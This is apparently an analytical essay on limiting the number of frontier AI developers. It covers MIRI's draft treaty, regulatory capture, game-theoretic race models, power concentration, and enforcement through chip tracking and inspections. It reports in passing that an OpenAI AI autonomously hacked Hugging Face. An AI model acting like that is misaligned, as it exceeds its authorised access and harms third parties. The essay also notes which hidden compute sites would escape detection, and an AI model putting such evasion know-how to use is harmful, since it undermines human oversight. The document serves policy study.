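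The prohibition would apply to every state, but states would have very unequal authority over it. The agreement's Executive Council would begin with two members, China and the United States, and could act only when both agreed. Either could veto a decision by the technical body that would do the daily work. The council could add members later.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave more influence to other countries. Its 15-member council consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by all the parties. The council made most decisions by majority vote. If the inspectors didn't answer an application within 30 days or ask for more time, the developer could go ahead.

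The newer draft is probably easier for the two leading powers to accept, and a council of two can decide quickly if its members get along. But the draft gives each of them a lot of control over everyone else's technology. For example, a sale of chipmaking equipment from one member state to another would need the council's consent, so either China or the United States could stop a third country from building a modern chip industry. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would restrict the total amount of computing but give the two governments even more power over late entrants.

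The ban also allows exemptions. The technical body could authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director considered safe, unless China or the United States objected. The earlier draft required two thirds of the council to approve. An organisation with such an authorisation would effectively have a licence. There are good reasons to allow a large medical model, but someone would have to decide which applicants were really building one.

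### Why exempt nobody?

The argument against exemptions starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its builders intend. Developers don't write a model's goals into its code, and they can't read its weights well enough to tell why it made a choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Well-intentioned developers and national governments have the same problem. Scher and colleagues say that nobody has the missing knowledge, "including regulators or an international standards body".

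If this is right, a short list of licensed developers reduces the number of attempts but does little to make any single attempt safer. Better training methods could also leak from an exempt project such as MAGIC, and the exemption would make violations harder to recognise. Under a ban with no exemptions, any very large training run is a violation. If one organisation is allowed to make such runs, an inspector who finds one also has to establish who is responsible and whether they have permission.

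Scher and colleagues offer a separate argument to people who expect alignment to be easy. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. An exemption would still require everyone else to trust those people.

The weak point is the step from "nobody knows how to do this safely" to "it doesn't matter who does it". Nobody knew how to fly safely in 1905, but some pilots were more careful than others. A developer that increases a model's abilities in small steps, tests it at each step and is able to stop may well be less dangerous than one that is rushing to beat a rival. MIRI's position is much stronger if people could not recover from the first serious failure, because small steps help only if the warning signs come before the catastrophe. The drafters expect much harder alignment problems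 to appear only in advanced systems, when a mistake might be irreversible.

### How would researchers learn enough to end the ban?

That expectation creates a problem for the ban. If the hardest problems appear only in advanced systems, researchers banned from building those systems can't observe the problems or test solutions. The draft suggests that governments might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers have had several years of success. But success on models from 2025 would not show that a method works on far more capable ones, so the ban could last indefinitely or be lifted on the basis of untested theory.

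The research restrictions make this harder. Many techniques for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful, so a regulator might classify the same discovery as alignment research or as a prohibited improvement in training. And if governments stop universities from teaching prohibited methods, the number of people who understand them will fall over several decades, while a secret project would not be limited in this way.

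MIRI's partial answer is that researchers could study today's largest models for as long as they liked and, with approval, train models up to the ceiling. Much about how today's models work is still unknown, so this is probably enough for many years of useful research, especially on reading a model's internal processes. It is much less clear whether this research would be enough to justify building a superintelligence.

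Many developers hope for a shorter halt, during which AI systems would do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an "irresponsible gamble". They think early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be unsafe to use. This is a serious problem for Plan A, which relies on models at the level of top human experts. But Plan A's supporters rightly point out that treaties tend to collapse, and if an agreement lasts only five years, the world needs to have learned something useful by then.

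One possible condition for ending MIRI's halt is the creation of a development project under global monitoring. Ending the ban might therefore mean authorising a pooled project, so MIRI's proposal differs from MAGIC largely in when such a project should begin.

### The case against any mandatory limit

Opponents of mandatory limits usually begin with regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation because it can protect them, above all by keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Capture can happen without bribery, because companies know the technology better than the regulator does, hire its former staff, and care more about each decision than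 the public does.

A numerical limit makes the incentive much stronger. Suppose N licensed developers share a total yearly profit P equally, and one more developer joins without changing the total. Each existing developer then loses

P/N − P/(N + 1) = P/(N(N + 1))

If P is $60 billion, a fourth developer costs each of the existing three $5 billion a year, while a thirty-first costs each of the existing thirty only about $65 million. Three developers therefore have far more reason than thirty to lobby against a newcomer, and there are fewer of them to organise. In reality, competition would probably also reduce the total profit, giving them another reason to object.

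AI companies have given critics some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When the leading developers discussed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published on the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, included the accusation that they wanted to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

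However, the reasons for a policy can be sound even if the companies supporting it would benefit, and the companies' interests differ. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models. A company that expects to lead without protection may prefer to have no regulator.

Developers of open models have more to lose. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, and the technology writer Kevin Xu worry that new rules could restrict or ban open models on purpose or by accident. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), they argue that open source "is safe, secure, and drives economic growth". The economic point is easy to defend, because a company that can download a model doesn't have to pay to train one or accept a supplier's terms. The safety claim is more doubtful at the frontier. Anyone can inspect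 and repair ordinary open software, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, and the developer can't withdraw them after release if the model turns out to be dangerous.

A closed list could also make poorer countries more dependent on the countries that hold the licences. In June 2026 the US government prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models, an action that Lambert and Xu cite as a possible sign of more regulation. It could not have blocked their use of a model they had already downloaded. If Western governments restricted open models, customers elsewhere might turn to Chinese ones. *Model Panic* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, argues that policymakers' alarm about open models is understandable but gives ground to China. This objection is strong against a Western licensing scheme but weaker against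 a global one that includes China.

The civil-liberties objection applies most directly to MIRI's research restrictions. A government that prohibits people from publishing or teaching a training method restricts speech. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear secrecy as a precedent, since US law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. The Supreme Court's best opportunity to decide came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

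### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The United States has so far chosen to rely on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

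The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and to stop the models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside evaluations, and independent board committees to review reports on how the controls are working. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump, who opposes federal legislation on AI, called the agreement "morally binding". The agreement does not require newcomers to get a licence before training a large model.

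Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the joint commitment "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), though he thought it left important questions open. In Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, he complains that the goal of an earlier voluntary White House plan for testing models was unclear.

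Critics objected that the companies would be supervising themselves. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, wrote in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies could define the scope of their own oversight. Görgen pointed out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that no public authority would receive the reports or punish a violation, while governments in the Global South watched "from the sidelines". So poorer countries can be shut out of decisions about AI even when nobody limits the number of developers.

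The Joint Commitment avoids the problem of a regulator that blocks new competitors, but the conflict of interest behind that problem remains, because the leading companies still control how strictly the rules apply to them.

Many opponents of licensing would rely on lawsuits instead. Liability doesn't require a list of approved developers, and it gives a company a reason to be careful even if regulators know less than it does. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action because its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the AI acted autonomously. Lawsuits work for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but they work badly for a disaster that would bankrupt any developer, and they can't work if nobody is left to sue.

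### When the market limits entry

Rejecting a licensing system doesn't guarantee that newcomers can compete. A developer needs chips, data and a way to reach customers, and a few large companies control much of all three. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame earlier failures to regulate the technology industry for concentrated markets and secretive companies. People now use AI through the large companies' search engines, browsers and app stores. A cloud company can also keep a smaller developer from training a large model by selling the capacity to someone else. The developer could appeal in court against a licensing authority's refusal, but it usually has no right to demand an explanation from a cloud company.

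A financial crash could concentrate the industry further. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the American railways and warns that the dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the present market is open to all, but a numerical limit could still be worse. A dozen developers had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 despite high costs, whereas a limit of three licences would stop a fourth developer however much it could spend. Governments could also deal with concentration more directly, by using competition law or guaranteeing access to computing power.

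Neither supporters of an equal ban nor opponents of mandatory limits trust anyone to choose the licensed developers. MIRI argues that no official could recognise a safe developer of superintelligence, because nobody knows what one would look like. Free-market critics argue that even an official who could recognise one would be under pressure to favour influential companies. Better alignment research might eventually answer MIRI's objection, but it wouldn't reduce that pressure. Independent courts and published reasons for each decision would help reduce favouritism, though officials still wouldn't know which model is safe.

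Both alternatives to licences still require trusting someone. Without mandatory limits, the largest companies largely decide who can compete. Under MIRI's agreement, officials would still decide which training methods belong on the whitelist and which projects may exceed the ceiling, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby them.

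## Does having fewer developers reduce the danger?

Every numerical limit assumes that fewer developers means less danger. The simplest argument for this is arithmetic. If each developer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers causes one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, this is 5.9% for three developers and 33% for twenty.

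But developers' failures may have a common cause. Suppose they all use the same training method, and there is a 2% chance that it produces a model nobody can control. Then either all of them fail or none do, and the risk is 2% however many developers there are. The table also gives two cases in between. Each developer's risk is 2% in every case, but the share that comes from a common cause varies.

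| Developers | No common cause | Half from a common cause | Nine tenths from a common cause | All from a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 5.7% | 2% |
| 30 | 45% | 27% | 7.6% | 2% |

The column that applies depends on the kind of failure. The leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, hire each other's researchers and read many of the same papers. A shared compute cap would make their models more alike, because those near the cap would be similar in size. If the usual alignment methods stop working at some level of capability, several developers would probably find out at about the same time. Alignment failures therefore probably belong closer to the right of the table. MIRI's claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence implies that these failures belong in the last column, with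 a figure far above 2%.

Theft, sabotage by an employee and reckless management depend much more on the organisation, so they are closer to the left. A short list of licensed developers should therefore do more to prevent the theft of a dangerous model than to stop developers from building one they can't control.

The arithmetic also treats p as fixed. If each training run carries a risk, three developers that take over the hardware of thirty could do as many dangerous runs as before. p may also depend on n, because a developer with many rivals may take fewer precautions.

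### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this last effect, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

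A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity: at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which loses it ε/n. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

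s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en

Once there are enough teams that they start cutting precautions, doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety level. The table shows the risk of disaster calculated from the model's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2. These values make the gap between the best and worst possible teams matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
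|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Cutting the number of teams from twenty to five still leaves a risk of at least 60%, while cutting it from five to two lowers the risk much more. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of e and µ, but if real races follow a similar pattern, a limit of ten or fifteen licences would do little to reduce the danger.

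More teams can also make the race safer. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can become more dangerous when they know about each other's progress. A leading team cuts its precautions to stay ahead if it learns that a rival is close, and has less reason to do so if it knows nothing about its rivals. This would be a problem if a few licensed developers inspected one another, because each would know roughly how far along the others were.

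### What later models change

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is decisive. They also find that when states have information about their rivals, those that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close compete harder. In races where luck also matters, the reduction in competition is often the larger effect, so openness often makes the race safer.

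The original model also assumes that only the winning team's AI can cause a disaster. If a losing team's AI can cause one too, extra teams are more dangerous than the model suggests, because the losers tend to be the weaker teams that take the fewest safety precautions.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the further the leading firm gets ahead of it, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves, without any government telling them to, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. But pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

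This result is the opposite of the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. It is probably a better guide for licensed developers, because they can speed up again when a rival does, while Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once and can't react. A small group of licensed developers should therefore probably know more about each other's progress. However, the result comes from a model with only two firms, so it doesn't show how much harder pacing would be with ten.

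Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate the effect of adding developers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable, and always uses 5% for safety research. Laboratories that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

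A laboratory will accept one more month of delay only if this reduces the total danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's main example, the required reduction is 5.0% a month with two laboratories, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. If one rule sets the pace for everyone, speed can't win the prize, and a reduction of only 0.25% is enough.

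| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule that delays them by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

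The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the probabilities are no more reliable than that guess. They also depend on the assumption that an additional laboratory adds danger only if it makes the others go faster. When Gan instead lets each laboratory add its own danger, the laboratories sometimes race less hard as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one laboratory to five.

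Removing one of three laboratories lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while keeping all three and setting the best common pace lowers it by 69. Even the rule with a maximum delay of a year lowers the risk slightly more than removing a laboratory does. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its compute to safety, the risk would fall to about 54%, almost the same as with two laboratories. The pace of development therefore matters more in this model than the number of developers, and a government with limited political capital might do better to use it to regulate the pace.

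Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group if each had to publish every finding immediately. This is because none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. The result supports the argument for open research in Plan A, although in practice publication would be slower and incomplete, and would also help foreign rivals.

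Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. In their model, once there are enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm could sincerely want rules that slow everyone down, so its support for regulation is not necessarily an attempt at regulatory capture.

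They also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of those resources on safety. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to slow down.

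### How a cap changes the race

None of these models includes a compute cap, but they suggest some of its effects. Under a cap, no team can win simply by training a larger model than everyone else. This could make the race more dangerous. If scale was the main difference between developers, a cap brings them closer together, so a developer that cuts its precautions is more likely to move into first place. This corresponds to a lower µ in *Racing to the Precipice*. With three teams that know each other's capabilities and e = 1, reducing µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 53% to 75%.

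However, if a system powerful enough to dominate the world takes more compute than the cap allows, coming first is worth much less and a rival's lead is easier to tolerate. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might well have this effect for some years, but a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP probably wouldn't, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than a tenth of that. Developers would still compete on algorithms, experiments and reinforcement learning, and could still gain time by testing less. Some other limit on the speed of development is therefore much more important under a high cap than under a low one.

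A per-run cap is also weaker than Gan's common rule, because it hardly restricts experiments. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about resources is a reason not to combine a short list of licensed developers with tight hardware quotas. With only three developers, halving their chips would delay AGI but could lead them to spend less on safety. A per-run cap lets them keep the chips, and a licence could require them to use some for safety research.

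### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) is the most direct comparison of one developer with several. It considers what would happen if all Western AGI development moved into a single project while China stayed outside it.

A single project would reduce racing within the West, but probably not by much, because teams inside the project might compete with each other, and governments could slow a race between several projects by regulating them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

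The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips in one project could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down later. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had created the project to beat China, pausing it at the crucial moment would be politically difficult.

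Centralising could also either help or hurt security. A single project has fewer systems to protect and can expect more help from the government, but it is also a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services would try harder, and perhaps sooner, to steal from it. A very large project could have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

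Hadshar and Davidson find it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They say this could be wrong if governments are unable to secure several projects or to regulate the race between them, if China does not speed up much, or if somebody designs a single project with reliable limits on its power. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that a higher estimate could change their conclusion.

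One critic replied online that this analysis had left out the main argument for centralising, which is that each project that builds an AGI takes a separate risk of building a misaligned one. The critic thinks destruction is easier than defence, so having an aligned AI three months before someone else builds a misaligned one would not help much. On this view, the world should make as few attempts at AGI as possible, even if nobody is racing. The critic also questioned the security argument, pointing out that if a thief has a 50% chance of robbing one central project but a 33% chance with each of three projects, the chance of at least one theft is higher with three, at 70%.

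One of the authors answered that a single success might protect everyone. A responsible laboratory could find a method of alignment and share it, or prove that the usual training methods are dangerous, which would change how every other laboratory and government behaved. Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of solving alignment:

| Projects | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
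| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Five projects are much better than one if a single success is enough, but much worse if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The author thinks the first condition fits present systems better and will for a few years, but that the second could fit better once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation. That seems right, and it suggests allowing fewer developers as models become more capable. But the critic doubted that companies would give a valuable safety discovery to their competitors, and had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products.

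They also disagreed about what "centralised" means. The critic said development is already centralised if regulators decide who may train which models. The author uses the term only for a single project that does all the pre-training, and thinks the best arrangements with several projects would include strict approval of new training runs. A short list of licensed developers would therefore count as centralised for the critic but not for the author.

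The comparison weakens the case for an international limit less than the case for a Western one. If China had agreed to the list and had developers on it, it would have less reason to speed up or steal weights in response, though the objection about power would remain.

### How a short list concentrates power

A monopoly removes most of the outsiders who could expose its wrongdoing. For example, someone in charge of a project might secretly train its models to be loyal to them. If there is only one project, nearly everyone who understands frontier models well enough to notice works for that person.

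Competition also makes developers sell access to their models. A company with rivals has to offer good models soon and at a reasonable price, or customers leave. A single project could keep its best models for itself, leaving outsiders with much weaker AI to check its claims, build businesses or defend themselves. Three licensed developers would still have some reason to sell, but less reason than thirty would, especially if the law protected them from new entrants.

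The third problem is closeness to government. A president has only so much time, so the fewer developers there are, the more closely the government can work with each. The developer gains the state's money and authority, and the government gains control of the most capable AI. Somebody who wanted to seize power would have to win over or disable more developers if the country had several strong and fairly independent ones.

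These problems depend on where the developers are as well as how many exist. Three developers in three countries would be harder for one government to control than the ten in one country that Kokotajlo worries about. But a foreign developer protects people only if they can still use its models, and a government preparing to abuse its power could block access to those models.

Having several developers does little to restrain a government that can choose between them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department reduced its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns,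 while critics said the deal left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. A sole developer's refusal would have been much harder to get around, but it would also have given the government a much stronger reason to take the developer over.

Governments could use licence conditions to preserve some of the benefits of competition. Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Governments could also require it to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best. This would limit how far one project could get ahead, though each sale would add another place where weights must be guarded.

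Such conditions are weaker than real competition. In a competitive market, a company loses customers to its rivals if it treats them badly. A project that breaks its licence loses only what the authority is willing and able to take away, which may be nothing if the project has become more powerful than the authority. The conditions are more credible with three developers than with one, because the authority could suspend one licence and still have two other suppliers.

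### Has competition lowered safety effort?

Anthropic provided the clearest recent example in February 2026, when it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first version set capability levels and the precautions each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the precautions in place before its models reached the next level. The new version replaced that promise with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

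The company blamed competition. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is consistent with Gan's model, though the company had an obvious reason to blame its rivals for a decision that also suited it commercially. In the model, when one of three laboratories slows to the best common pace, the other two slow down a little and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

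The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure more generally. A developer that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful one, and governments face similar pressure if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

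There is also evidence that competition helps. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One developer's promise can therefore end up binding its rivals, even if that developer later weakens its own version.

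Both views may be right about different risks. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions, invents facts or deletes their files, so a company that fixes these problems gains business. They can't easily tell whether a model would behave well in a rare situation that could kill thousands of people, and most of the victims would not be the company's customers. Competition probably makes companies put more effort into the problems customers notice and leaves less time to work on the rare, catastrophic ones.

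This evidence comes from one industry over a few years. It can't show how the same companies would have behaved with two rivals instead of ten, so the case for a particular number still depends mostly on theoretical models. It does show that the pressure to race already exists among the leading developers, which would be the most likely to receive licences. Licensing only three or five of them would leave those rivals racing unless the licences also limited the pace of development.

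## Can a limit on developers be enforced?

Enforcing a limit on developers means keeping licensed developers within their terms, finding anyone who trains without a licence, and punishing both kinds of breach. An authority could supervise every licensed laboratory perfectly and still miss an unlicensed one, or find it and have no way to close it. Koopmanschap and Barten, in their July 2026 taxonomy of enforcement measures, start from the principle that somebody must monitor chips wherever there are enough of them to break an agreement. Their taxonomy covers tracking new chips, searching for hidden ones and supervising declared ones, but not what happens to those who break the agreement.

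### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory for them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reaches a registered data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and would stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, since nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

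Tracking a chip after its sale is harder. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, favours checking location by "ping", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of up to 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. CSET thinks the checks would produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but it also finds significant shortcomings, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. One body would need to know where every chip should be, however often it changed hands.

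Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of pings. Unless the inspections are random or at very short notice, an owner can move the chips before the inspectors arrive.

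Restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to Reuters, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But the agency that enforces the export controls has so few resources that stopping the smuggling is almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, suggested that the agency require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Any licensing authority would need at least this information. There should be less smuggling under a treaty that included China, because Chinese officials would help enforce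 it, though there could still be buyers in countries that had not joined.

### Finding clusters that nobody declared

Most frontier chips already have owners, and inspectors would have to find those chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only about 15% of the chips, although Epoch AI looked only for the biggest sites.

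Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. One automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

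The table compares those limits with the hardware needed for an unlicensed run, assuming H100s at 40% of their top speed.

| Unlicensed run (FLOP) | H100s to finish in 100 days | H100s to finish in a year | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 300 | 80 | No |
| 10²⁵ | 3,000 | 800 | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 8,000 | Probably, if the developer is in a hurry and hasn't disguised it |
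| 10²⁷ | 300,000 | 80,000 | Very likely, though a slow run could be hidden |

A limit on developers is therefore harder to enforce than the cap. *A Narrow Path*, for example, sets the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP but requires developers to have a licence from 10²⁵. Satellites could probably find a site that was about to exceed the ceiling, but a developer without a licence could do a 10²⁵ run in an ordinary-looking building. Requiring licences only from 10²⁶ FLOP would make the search easier, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not have needed one.

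For smaller sites, inspectors would depend mainly on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), by one of the MIRI drafters, lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research, many of which would also help to find forbidden training. Whistleblowers are high on the list. The US financial regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also have a right to search any site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none has ever used it.

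### Checking the licensed sites

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and work out how much training the chips could have done. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s can do about 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer reports a single run of 10²⁶, the inspectors have to find out what the chips did for the other 70% of the time. They could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the developer's records. They could also repeat part of a reported run with the same code and data, and check that the weights come out the same. If they still couldn't tell what the chips had been doing, the developer would have to switch them off.

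Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient because a complete shutdown is always available. That is technically true, but their analysis excludes commercial and sovereignty problems. Shutting down a licensed site would also cut off its customers, so the authority would need a very good reason to do it.

Better monitoring would make shutdowns less necessary. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that tools for telling training from ordinary use need to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. It also notes that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite distrusting each other, but they were not trying to hide the existence of their arsenals.

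Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the rules into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor could prove to an inspector that the AI chip had done only approved work, or block forbidden jobs. Tampering with the enclosure would disable the device. The AI chip might also need an operating licence that expires regularly, so an authority could shut it down remotely by declining to renew the licence.

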